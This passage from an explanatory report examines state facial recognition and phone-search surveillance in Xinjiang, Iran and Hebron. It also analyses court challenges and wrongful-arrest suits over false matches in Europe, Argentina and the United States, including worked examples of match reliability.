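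Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examined a leaked police list of 50,000 "violent and terrorist" multimedia files. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs*, the police compared the list with data from two apps that residents had to install. China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation* quotes the findings that the searches turned up matching files on the phones of about 1,400 residents, and that 57 per cent of these files appeared to be common Islamic religious material.

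The searches produced a match for roughly one person for every 860 phones searched. That low a yield makes it very hard to argue that such a large intrusion was proportionate under human rights law. Gizmodo noted that some of the files on the police list were violent by most people's definition, but the system treated a Quran recording and a violent video as the same kind of match.

In August 2024, the UN office said that many of the problematic laws and policies in Xinjiang remained in place. Closing the camps would not free everyone, because courts in the region sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, ten times as many as the year before. The IJOP may also have spread beyond Xinjiang, since a procurement document from January 2020 shows CETC building an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population. The copied app and the bulletins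 date from 2017 and the Aksu List from 2018, so they are strong evidence about the years of mass detention but weak evidence about how police use the IJOP in 2026.

### Cameras and compulsory veiling in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody after officers arrested her for allegedly breaking that law, and the state violently suppressed the protests that followed. Iran has never admitted the UN fact-finding mission created that November. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) records that Iran answered 12 of the mission's 44 letters, without supplying the underlying information. Iran also sent a written threat against the mission's members, which its diplomats later attributed to a difference in cultural perceptions.

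The best evidence of the cameras comes from the Iranian authorities' own announcements. In April 2023, the police said they would use "smart" cameras to identify unveiled women and send them warnings, and presented this as a way to avoid confrontations. That June, a police spokesman said the police had sent almost a million warning messages to women seen unveiled in cars, impounded 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. The police had an interest in sounding effective, so the totals may be too high, but there is little reason to doubt that the programme exists.

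The UN mission's March 2025 report described an app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public use to report an unveiled woman in a vehicle by entering the number plate, place and time. The system flags the car and sends its registered owner a text message threatening to impound the car if the owner ignores the warnings. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and southern Iran, and facial recognition software at the entrance to a Tehran university.

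It is less clear how often software recognises a woman's face. A number plate is enough to identify a car's owner, so a text message to the owner does not prove that facial recognition was used. The owner may not be the woman somebody reported.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that Iran had committed the crime against humanity of gender persecution in suppressing the protests, and in 2025 it found that the persecution had continued. Those findings cover a much wider pattern of abuse, including arbitrary detention and unfair trials, and do not depend on the use of cameras. Compulsory veiling is decades older than the technology, but the cameras and the app have made it easier to enforce, because the state can now punish a woman without an officer having to stop her.

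### Face scans at checkpoints in Hebron

*Automated Apartheid* (2023), a report by Amnesty International, describes a facial recognition system called Red Wolf at Israeli military checkpoints in Hebron, a West Bank city where Israeli settlers live among Palestinians under army control. A camera scans the faces of Palestinians entering a checkpoint, and the software compares them with databases that contain only Palestinians. If it finds a match, it shows the soldier whether to let the person through, question them or arrest them. Soldiers can refuse passage to anyone the system doesn't recognize, even someone on the way home. The system also adds new faces to its database without consent.

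Amnesty relied on interviews with residents, its own visits, and testimony from soldiers collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group of former soldiers. Residents could describe the cameras and being turned away, but they could not see the screen, so the account of how Red Wolf classifies people comes mainly from the soldiers. Human Rights Watch had a copy of the software it investigated in Xinjiang, but Amnesty had no copy of Red Wolf and no leaked records of how many people the system turned away.

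The Israeli military told The New York Times that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' daily lives, and that it could not discuss its intelligence capabilities. The military neither confirmed nor denied Amnesty's account in that reply. Israel also rejects the charge of apartheid, which Amnesty bases on the whole system of control over Palestinians, not only the cameras.

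Soldiers restricted Palestinians' movement in Hebron long before they had facial recognition, but Red Wolf may have changed who gets through, since residents can now be turned back just because their faces are missing from the database. The evidence of discrimination is also more direct for Red Wolf than in the IJOP's code. According to Amnesty, Red Wolf checks faces against databases built only for Palestinians, whereas the IJOP gathered data on everyone in Xinjiang and officials then detained Uyghurs.

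## Challenging police facial recognition in court

Uyghurs whom the IJOP flagged could not realistically challenge it in court, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Elsewhere, people have sued over facial recognition with mixed results. A protester won against Russia, and a digital rights group persuaded judges in Buenos Aires to suspend the city's system. A campaigner in Cardiff won on three of five grounds, but a later claim in London failed. Several suits against US immigration agencies are still open.

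### The human rights test

The European cases rest on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty between the members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Article 8 protects private life, Article 10 freedom of expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. A state may limit these rights if it can justify doing so, and courts test the justification in four steps.

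1. Interference. The claimant has to show that the state interfered with the right. Turning someone's face into a template interferes with private life even if the software deletes the template moments later, but it can be hard to prove that this happened.
2. Law. The state needs a legal basis that people can find and understand, with safeguards against arbitrary use. Officers may have some discretion, as long as clear rules limit it.
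3. Legitimate aim. The interference must serve a purpose that the Convention allows, such as preventing crime. Governments can nearly always name one.
4. Necessity. The interference must meet a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim in the human rights sense.

A state that fails any of the last three steps loses the case. If it fails the second, it can write clearer rules and keep using the technology, but if it fails the fourth, it should not have used the technology in that way at all, however good its rules were.

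### A protester in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protest. Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* recounts that police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel while routinely monitoring the internet. According to Glukhin, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of the demonstration. Russian law usually let people protest alone without notice, but the authorities treated the cardboard figure as an object that required notice.

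Glukhin could not prove directly that police had used facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly, Russia did not deny it, and there were many reports of police using it to identify other protesters. Without that inference, his case would probably have failed at the outset, since the police held all the records.

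In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia violated Articles 8 and 10 when police used facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. The Federal Bar Association's *Glukhin v. Russia* recounts Russia's argument that domestic law authorised the technology and that it was an effective way to keep public order. The judges doubted that the law was clear enough, because it seemed to let police process biometric data for almost any kind of court case, but they decided the case on necessity. They found that identifying and arresting Glukhin, who had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody, did not meet a pressing social need and could deter others from protesting.

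In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges called facial recognition highly intrusive but left room for police to use it under detailed rules and strong safeguards, with the strongest needed for live facial recognition (Cocito, 2024). They might well rule differently in a case about a search for a murderer.

The court ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. It had jurisdiction because the events took place in 2019, and Russia remained bound by the Convention until September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it. But in June 2022 Russia passed a law against carrying out any of the court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, and Glukhin's became final in October 2023. The Council's Committee of Ministers supervises compliance but cannot make Russia pay, so Glukhin is unlikely to receive the money.

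### The Bridges case in Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him. The force did not contest that its system had recorded his face. It had used the technology about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people.

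Bridges lost in the lower court in 2019 and appealed on five grounds. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of them in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

The first successful ground concerned the quality of the law, because officers had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force's lists included people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, a category that could cover almost anyone. The second was that the force had based its data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before risky uses of personal data, on the mistaken view that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.

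Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether a policy might have a discriminatory effect. South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias. A claimant can therefore win on this ground without proving bias, which is useful when only the vendor and the police can test the software.

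Bridges lost on proportionality under human rights law. The court weighed the potentially great benefits of the cameras against their effect on him, which it considered minor, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned. This makes some sense in a claim about one person's rights, but it lets a court find a system proportionate without asking whether the resulting arrests justified half a million scans. The remaining ground, about a policy document, failed because the statute requiring the document came into force only after both deployments.

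The court granted a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but did not order them to stop or to pay damages. South Wales Police did not appeal, and later resumed live facial recognition under revised rules. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022. The equality ruling also led South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police to have the National Physical Laboratory test their live system, which provided evidence that had been missing when Bridges sued. In 2023, the laboratory reported no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but more false matches of Black people at lower thresholds.

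### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was on the police watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who has observed many deployments and argues that the cameras deter people from protesting.

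Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo argued, relying on Bridges, that the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use it. They did not claim that the technology was unlawful in principle. The High Court of Justice dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

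The policy allows deployments in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events or important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be in a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment each time, including of the risk of deterring lawful protest. The claimants objected that officers could choose hotspots partly on "operational experience", which might mean a hunch. The court read the phrase as the force's collective experience, which officers had to combine with crime data and intelligence. It also rejected the argument that the policy let police deploy wherever there were crowds, because the number of passers-by was not one of the criteria.

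The court did not accept that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since Bridges, although the way police use it has changed. During a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, nearly as many as South Wales Police may have scanned in all the deployments described in Bridges. But if courts judge the effect on each person separately, as they did in Bridges, scanning more people does not make the system more intrusive in law.

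The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty, so those questions remain open. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges' remark that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The court also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, because it was opinion and she had acted as an advocate. It refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked, since neither point would settle whether the policy was lawful. A future claimant with good data on false matches by ethnic group would bring a substantially different case.

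The ruling also has limited bearing on what happened to Thompson. Officers stopped him more than six months before the force adopted the policy the court examined, and the claim did not cover earlier versions. Under the newer policy, police could still put his brother on a watchlist, and the software could still confuse the two men.

### The police case for live facial recognition

AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argues policing "will fail" unless it can use technology to keep pace with criminals. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests, including that of a registered sex offender who received a two-year prison sentence. Police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras.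 Arrests do not always lead to convictions, and police might have found some of these people anyway, but finding them in a crowd by eye would be very hard.

The force's annual report for the year to September 2025 recorded 962 arrests after live facial recognition alerts. The system scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. The technology has improved a great deal since the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of South Wales Police's 2,470 alerts were false.

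Police usually divide false alerts by faces scanned, which gives about one in 300,000. This is the right figure for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a mistaken stop. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which was about one in 200. Both rates are low, but eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Although ten cases are too few to establish how biased the system is, the pattern deserves more investigation than the claimants in London gave it.

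The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused police of "rushing ahead" without regulation, and Big Brother Watch wanted the force to wait until Parliament had legislated. In November, Privacy International (2026) reported that the force had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use facial recognition on their phones to identify people on the spot. The High Court ruled only on the live camera policy. An officer using a phone chooses which person to scan, so the rules on hotspots would not determine whom officers may scan.

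### Searches beyond the fugitive list in Buenos Aires

In 2019, the government of Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to look for people on a national list of fugitives wanted by the courts. The list contained mistakes. That year, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because an entry for another man of the same name carried his identity number, an error that better face-matching software would not have prevented.

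The Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA), a digital rights group, challenged the system in the city's courts. The most important evidence came from records of the city's requests to the national identity registry, which holds citizens' photographs and other biometric data. The list had roughly 40,000 names, but the city had requested data on millions of people, including politicians, journalists and human rights activists. In April 2022, Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system.

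City officials denied misusing the system. A request to the registry does not prove that the cameras then searched for that person, because a city government may have other reasons to check someone's identity. But the city had told the public that the system was for finding fugitives, and the gap between the two numbers was too large for the court to rely on that assurance.

In September 2022, another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had deployed the system unconstitutionally, without oversight that its own legislation required. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The city could restart the system only after adding the missing safeguards, including independent oversight and an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights. The claimants won largely because the city had ignored its own rules, so they did not have to show that facial recognition was always disproportionate.

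### Face scans by US immigration agents

Claimants in American courts have to show that the government violated the US Constitution or a statute; the European four-step test does not apply. The recent suits combine several legal theories, and most concern Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using in May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that these databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images.

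The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, says the app is subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data use. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* contrasts this with an internal document obtained by 404 Media. According to the document, people cannot decline a scan, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

Illinois and the city of Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, they argue that the wider immigration operation intruded on powers the Constitution reserves to the states, went beyond what Congress had authorised and broke the law on how agencies make decisions. They want a declaration and an injunction that would make the agencies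 change their practices. The judge set 17 November for a ruling on the government's motion to dismiss. As of 1 November, the court had granted no relief.

In Oregon, a judge hearing a suit over warrantless immigration arrests has issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes sworn testimony that agents there used ELITE, Palantir's map of potential deportation targets, and court findings about a facial recognition tool. Because the suit challenges the arrests, the government could comply with the order and keep using the software. But the case put on record how agents combined the tools, information the government had not volunteered.

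The suit that deals most directly with surveillance is in Maine. In January 2026, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan separately filmed immigration agents at work in South Portland. Agents pointed phones at their faces and recorded at least one licence plate. One told Fagan that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". Another told Hilton she would go on a watchlist if she kept coming to such scenes. The women sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to film officials in public.

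In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine refused the two women an emergency order (*Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). The judge did not condone the agents' conduct, which was on video. But the women could not show that the alleged database existed or that they were in it, or even establish whether the agents had used government phones or run the pictures through Mobile Fortify. DHS called the agents' remarks "empty threats" that broke its own policy and said neither woman was in any database, but avoided saying whether it kept a database of observers. The judge also found the proposed order too vague. Government lawyers pointed out that agents would have no obvious way to recognise the women it protected.

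The claimants then obtained internal records and questioned agents under oath. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, states that one agent entered another observer, Carlyn Williams, in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained Williams and her spouse because of the entry. The same agent allegedly tried and failed to create a record on Hilton. If so, DHS may have been right that Hilton was in no database but wrong that the threats were empty. The motion also cites testimony by the department's official witness that threatening to designate someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique.

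These are one side's descriptions of the evidence, drawn from agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. They support the claims about records and intimidation much more strongly than the March evidence did. But a photograph of a face does not by itself prove that anyone ran a facial recognition search. The claimants want the court to have Williams's records archived, bar agents from using against them any information collected because of protected activity, and forbid the threats. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings up to 16 October and no ruling on the injunction.

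### What the courts ordered

| Case | Result | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhin | Won | €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs |
| Bridges | Won on three of five grounds | Declaration |
| Thompson and Carlo | Lost | None |
| Buenos Aires | Won | System suspended until the city adds safeguards |
| Oregon | Open | Preliminary injunction on warrantless arrests |
| Maine | Open | Emergency order refused |
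| Illinois and Chicago | Open | None as of 1 November 2026 |

Only the Buenos Aires courts stopped a facial recognition system. Glukhin won the strongest ruling on the merits, but Russia has refused to comply with such rulings. Bridges got a declaration that did not compel the police to do anything, yet British forces rewrote their rules because of it. Those rules then helped the Metropolitan Police win its case in 2026. A victory over unclear rules is progress for people who mainly fear arbitrary use, but it can backfire for campaigners who want police to stop using the technology, because better rules make the next deployment easier to defend.

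None of the British or Argentine orders compensated anyone whom police had stopped or arrested by mistake. Victims of wrongful arrest usually have to bring separate claims for damages.

### Who can sue, and how they find out

A claimant needs standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the case. British courts have made standing fairly easy to establish when the cameras are overt. Bridges only had to be near them, and the Metropolitan Police Commissioner accepted that both Thompson and Carlo could sue. In Argentina, an organisation such as ODIA can bring a collective claim to protect the rights of a group.

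Federal courts in the United States are stricter when someone asks for an order about future conduct. The claimant has to show a real and immediate threat that the wrong will happen again, not only that it happened before. In March, the Maine judge found that Hilton and Fagan had not shown this, partly because their lawyers had not submitted evidence of the times the two had stayed away from immigration operations out of fear. Williams has a better argument, since a record that has already led to one detention at the border could lead to another.

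People have to know that they were scanned before they can challenge it in court. British police use live facial recognition openly, so a passer-by can see the cameras or the signs. But the system deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match, so that person has no individual record to request. Someone whose face appears in a retrospective search may never hear of it unless it leads to an arrest. Glukhin had to infer the search from how quickly the police acted, and ODIA needed the city's request records. The agent phoned Williams to warn her that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist, but her lawyers needed the government's internal files to show what he had entered about her.

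## Claiming damages for arrests based on false matches

People arrested by American police because of a false match can sue for damages, but arresting the wrong person is not automatically unlawful. The claimant has to show that the police had too little evidence for the arrest and that the officer or the city is liable. Detroit has settled with two such claimants, and a third lost a suit against a Detroit detective in 2025. Suits in Florida, Kentucky, Nevada and North Dakota are still open.

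### From a search to a lawsuit

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued police over his arrest. His lawyers describe the case in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a statewide facial recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Police then put his photograph in a line-up with pictures of people who were not suspects, and a restaurant employee picked him.

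An officer named O'Connell obtained an arrest warrant with an affidavit, a written statement under oath. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that O'Connell left out the poor quality of the picture, Dillon's denial and the differences between his features and the suspect's. A McDonald's employee had also called the suspect a "regular", which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lives five hours away. A search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time. That is weak evidence by itself, because the cameras do not cover every road, but a judge would have wanted to know about it.

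Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. He spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to get out, and faced charges for months before the prosecutor dropped them. In June 2026, he sued the police department, two sheriff's offices and individual officers. According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, he wants compensation for distress, lost income and legal costs, punitive damages against two officers, and an order requiring the agencies to adopt rules and training.

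Detectives may also receive a match without the details of the search that produced it. Yu and Wessler describe one such case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, that of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator looking into fraud in Maryland sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county only that facial recognition software had identified her, and told police in two others that the suspect had been "recognized". Detectives thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams spent six months in jail, although social media posts could have placed her in Oklahoma.

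### How often the top candidate is right

A detective who receives a name needs to know how likely it is to be the right one. In a hypothetical example, police run 1,000 searches, and the offender is in the database in half of them. With a good image, the software finds the offender in 95 per cent of those 500 searches, or 475.

If the software always returns its best candidate, it names someone in all 1,000 searches and is right in 475 of them, or 47.5 per cent, even though it finds 95 per cent of the offenders it could find. Nearly all the wrong names come from the 500 searches in which there was no offender to find.

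If the operator sets a threshold that keeps those 475 correct matches but gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of searches for people who are not in the database, the software also returns five wrong names. With a poor image, the software might find only 60 per cent of the offenders who are in the database and give false alarms in 20 per cent of the other searches.

| Illustrative search | Right person returned | Wrong person returned | Chance the candidate is right |
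|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold, good image | 475 | 525 | 47.5% |
| Threshold, good image | 475 | 5 | about 99% |
| Threshold, poor image | 300 | 100 | 75% |

For simplicity, the last two rows assume that the software returns nobody when it misses an offender who is in the database.

The result also depends on how often the offender is in the database, which a detective usually can't know. If the offender were there one time in ten rather than one in two, the three figures would fall to 9.5, 91 and 25 per cent. The same software can therefore give a very strong lead or a very weak one, and the candidate's photograph looks equally convincing either way. The National Academies found that American investigators usually search without a threshold, so the first row is probably the closest to normal practice.

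### Why a line-up may add little

A witness's choice from a line-up is not fully independent of the software's match, although police often treat it as independent confirmation. The software searches for similar faces, so the wrong person it returns will often look like the offender. The others in the line-up usually look less like the offender, so the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

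In another illustrative example, a candidate from a search without a threshold is the right person 47.5 per cent of the time. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect in 60 per cent of line-ups, and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the offender in 10 per cent. If the witness picks the candidate, the chance that police have the right person rises to 84 per cent. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 52 per cent, so the line-up adds almost no evidence.

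A detective who compares the two photographs by eye has the same problem. Evidence such as fingerprints, phone locations or proof that the suspect was somewhere else is much more useful because it does not depend on appearance. In the New Jersey case of Nijeer Parks, according to Yu and Wessler, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to another person.

### Probable cause and the warrant

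The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest is a seizure. To make one, police need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that this person committed a crime. American courts refuse to put a percentage on probable cause, but it can be less than an even chance. A detective who has only a name and a photograph doesn't know whether the chance that the candidate is the right person is 47.5 per cent, which is arguably enough for an arrest, or 9.5 per cent. The detective also has to take account of evidence that points the other way.

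Claimants usually sue under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A warrant makes this harder, because a judge has already found probable cause. The claimant can challenge the warrant by showing that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, including by leaving out important facts. The court then adds the missing facts to the officer's affidavit and asks whether it would still have justified an arrest. Dillon's lawyers argue that no reasonable judge would have issued the warrant after reading all the facts.

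Leaving the face search out of an affidavit can also damage a prosecution. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* describes how Cleveland police did this when they applied to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found there, and prosecutors appealed. The face search had used Clearview AI, whose results carry a disclaimer about their reliability.

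In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Facial recognition had linked petrol station video to an old photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Woodruff sued for damages, but in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, without a trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that Oliver was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer, who planned to appeal, said investigators should have investigated further.

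Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has progressed further so far. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. Osorio's suit alleges that Kilmer settled on him without further investigation, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

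On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

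The main difference is that the Detroit detective had a witness and Kilmer, on Osorio's account, had only the match. The cases were also at different stages. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, so Osorio could still lose, whereas Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Together, the rulings give police an awkward incentive to hold a line-up after a match, because it can supply the corroboration that a court looks for even when the match has made the witness's choice nearly worthless.

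### Qualified immunity

Even a claimant who proves a violation may recover nothing from the officer, because qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless the right they violated was clearly established at the time. Judges usually look for earlier rulings on similar facts, from which a reasonable officer would have known that the conduct was unlawful.

The protection covers reasonable mistakes about probable cause. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2023), Nevada police had arrested a woman named Jackson for attempted child endangerment, and she argued that they had no evidence of the intent the crime requires. The judges did not decide whether she was right about Nevada law, because a reasonable officer could have believed there was probable cause.

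Officers have a weaker defence when the dispute is about what happened or what they told a judge. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2025) refused immunity to officers who arrested a driver in Hazel Park, because the facts bearing on probable cause were disputed. Law Officer's *9th Circuit Denies Qualified Immunity to Kent Officer Over Warrant Affidavit Omissions* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit also refused immunity to an officer in Washington state in December 2026, although that decision is not binding precedent. Victims of false matches may therefore do better by challenging what an affidavit left out than by asking for a new rule about facial recognition.

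Supporters of immunity say that officers should not have to pay for reasonable decisions in unsettled areas of law. Critics answer that the law may then never become settled. Cushing, in *qualified immunity*, quotes Judge Don Willett's complaint that "plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent". The problem is particularly acute with new technology because the first victims have few earlier cases to cite. Osorio has overcome it, at least for now, because Meredith treated an arrest without corroboration as a violation of an established right, whatever tool the detective had used.

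### A casino's match and a city's training in Reno

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are not liable merely because they employ an officer who broke the law. Under *White v. Washoe County*, a decision of the federal district court in Nevada, a claimant must allege that they were deprived of a constitutional right, that the city had a policy, that the policy amounted to deliberate indifference to that right, and that it was the "moving force" behind the violation. An unwritten custom or a failure to train can count as a policy. In *Miller v. Nye County*, a case about a deputy who shot a dog, the same court said that a failure-to-train claim needs either a pattern of similar violations or a situation that is likely to recur and that an untrained officer would probably handle unlawfully.

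The best test of this rule for facial recognition is the case of Jason Killinger, a UPS driver who visited the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break in September 2023. The casino's system matched him to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes police officer Richard Jager saying in body camera footage that the software "says it's a 100% match".

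Killinger had a driving licence with his photograph and a different name. He says he also offered a pay stub and his vehicle registration. Jager suspected that someone at the state licensing office had helped him get false papers. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that police could check Killinger's fingerprints. The fingerprints cleared Killinger after several hours in custody. Whether the police had probable cause depends on the evidence they had before the fingerprint check, which included a valid licence that contradicted the match.

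Jager accepted responsibility when questioned under oath before trial. The complaint quotes him as saying that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. This Is Reno (2026) reports that he also acknowledged he had never been trained in facial recognition. But Judge Miranda Du granted him qualified immunity for the arrest. He still faces claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence.

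In March 2026, the judge let Killinger add the city to the suit. Reno had no written policy on facial recognition, and Jager testified that officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. He said he had made such arrests many times, possibly hundreds. His testimony is strong evidence that the situation recurs, but it doesn't establish a pattern of violations, because many of those matches may have been correct or supported by other evidence. The suit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests across the department, which Killinger has yet to prove.

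Jager's lack of training makes his mistake look more reasonable, but it strengthens the case against the city that failed to train him. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) identifies training as the central question. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, began supporting Killinger in September.

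The casino settled a separate suit for an undisclosed sum. The company that supplied its software is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot check how the system produced its figure of 100 per cent. The police were in much the same position, since they relied on a private watchlist and a private threshold and had no rules for questioning either.

### Angela Lipps and the city of Fargo

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her allegations. A woman suspected of thefts from several banks had used a fake identity card. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search based on the card, and the software returned Lipps's social media photograph as a possible lead. The photograph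 on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match could have identified the wrong woman. Lipps says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance video, and that she had never been to North Dakota.

Police arrested her in July 2025. She spent about six months in custody, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and she was released on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and car.

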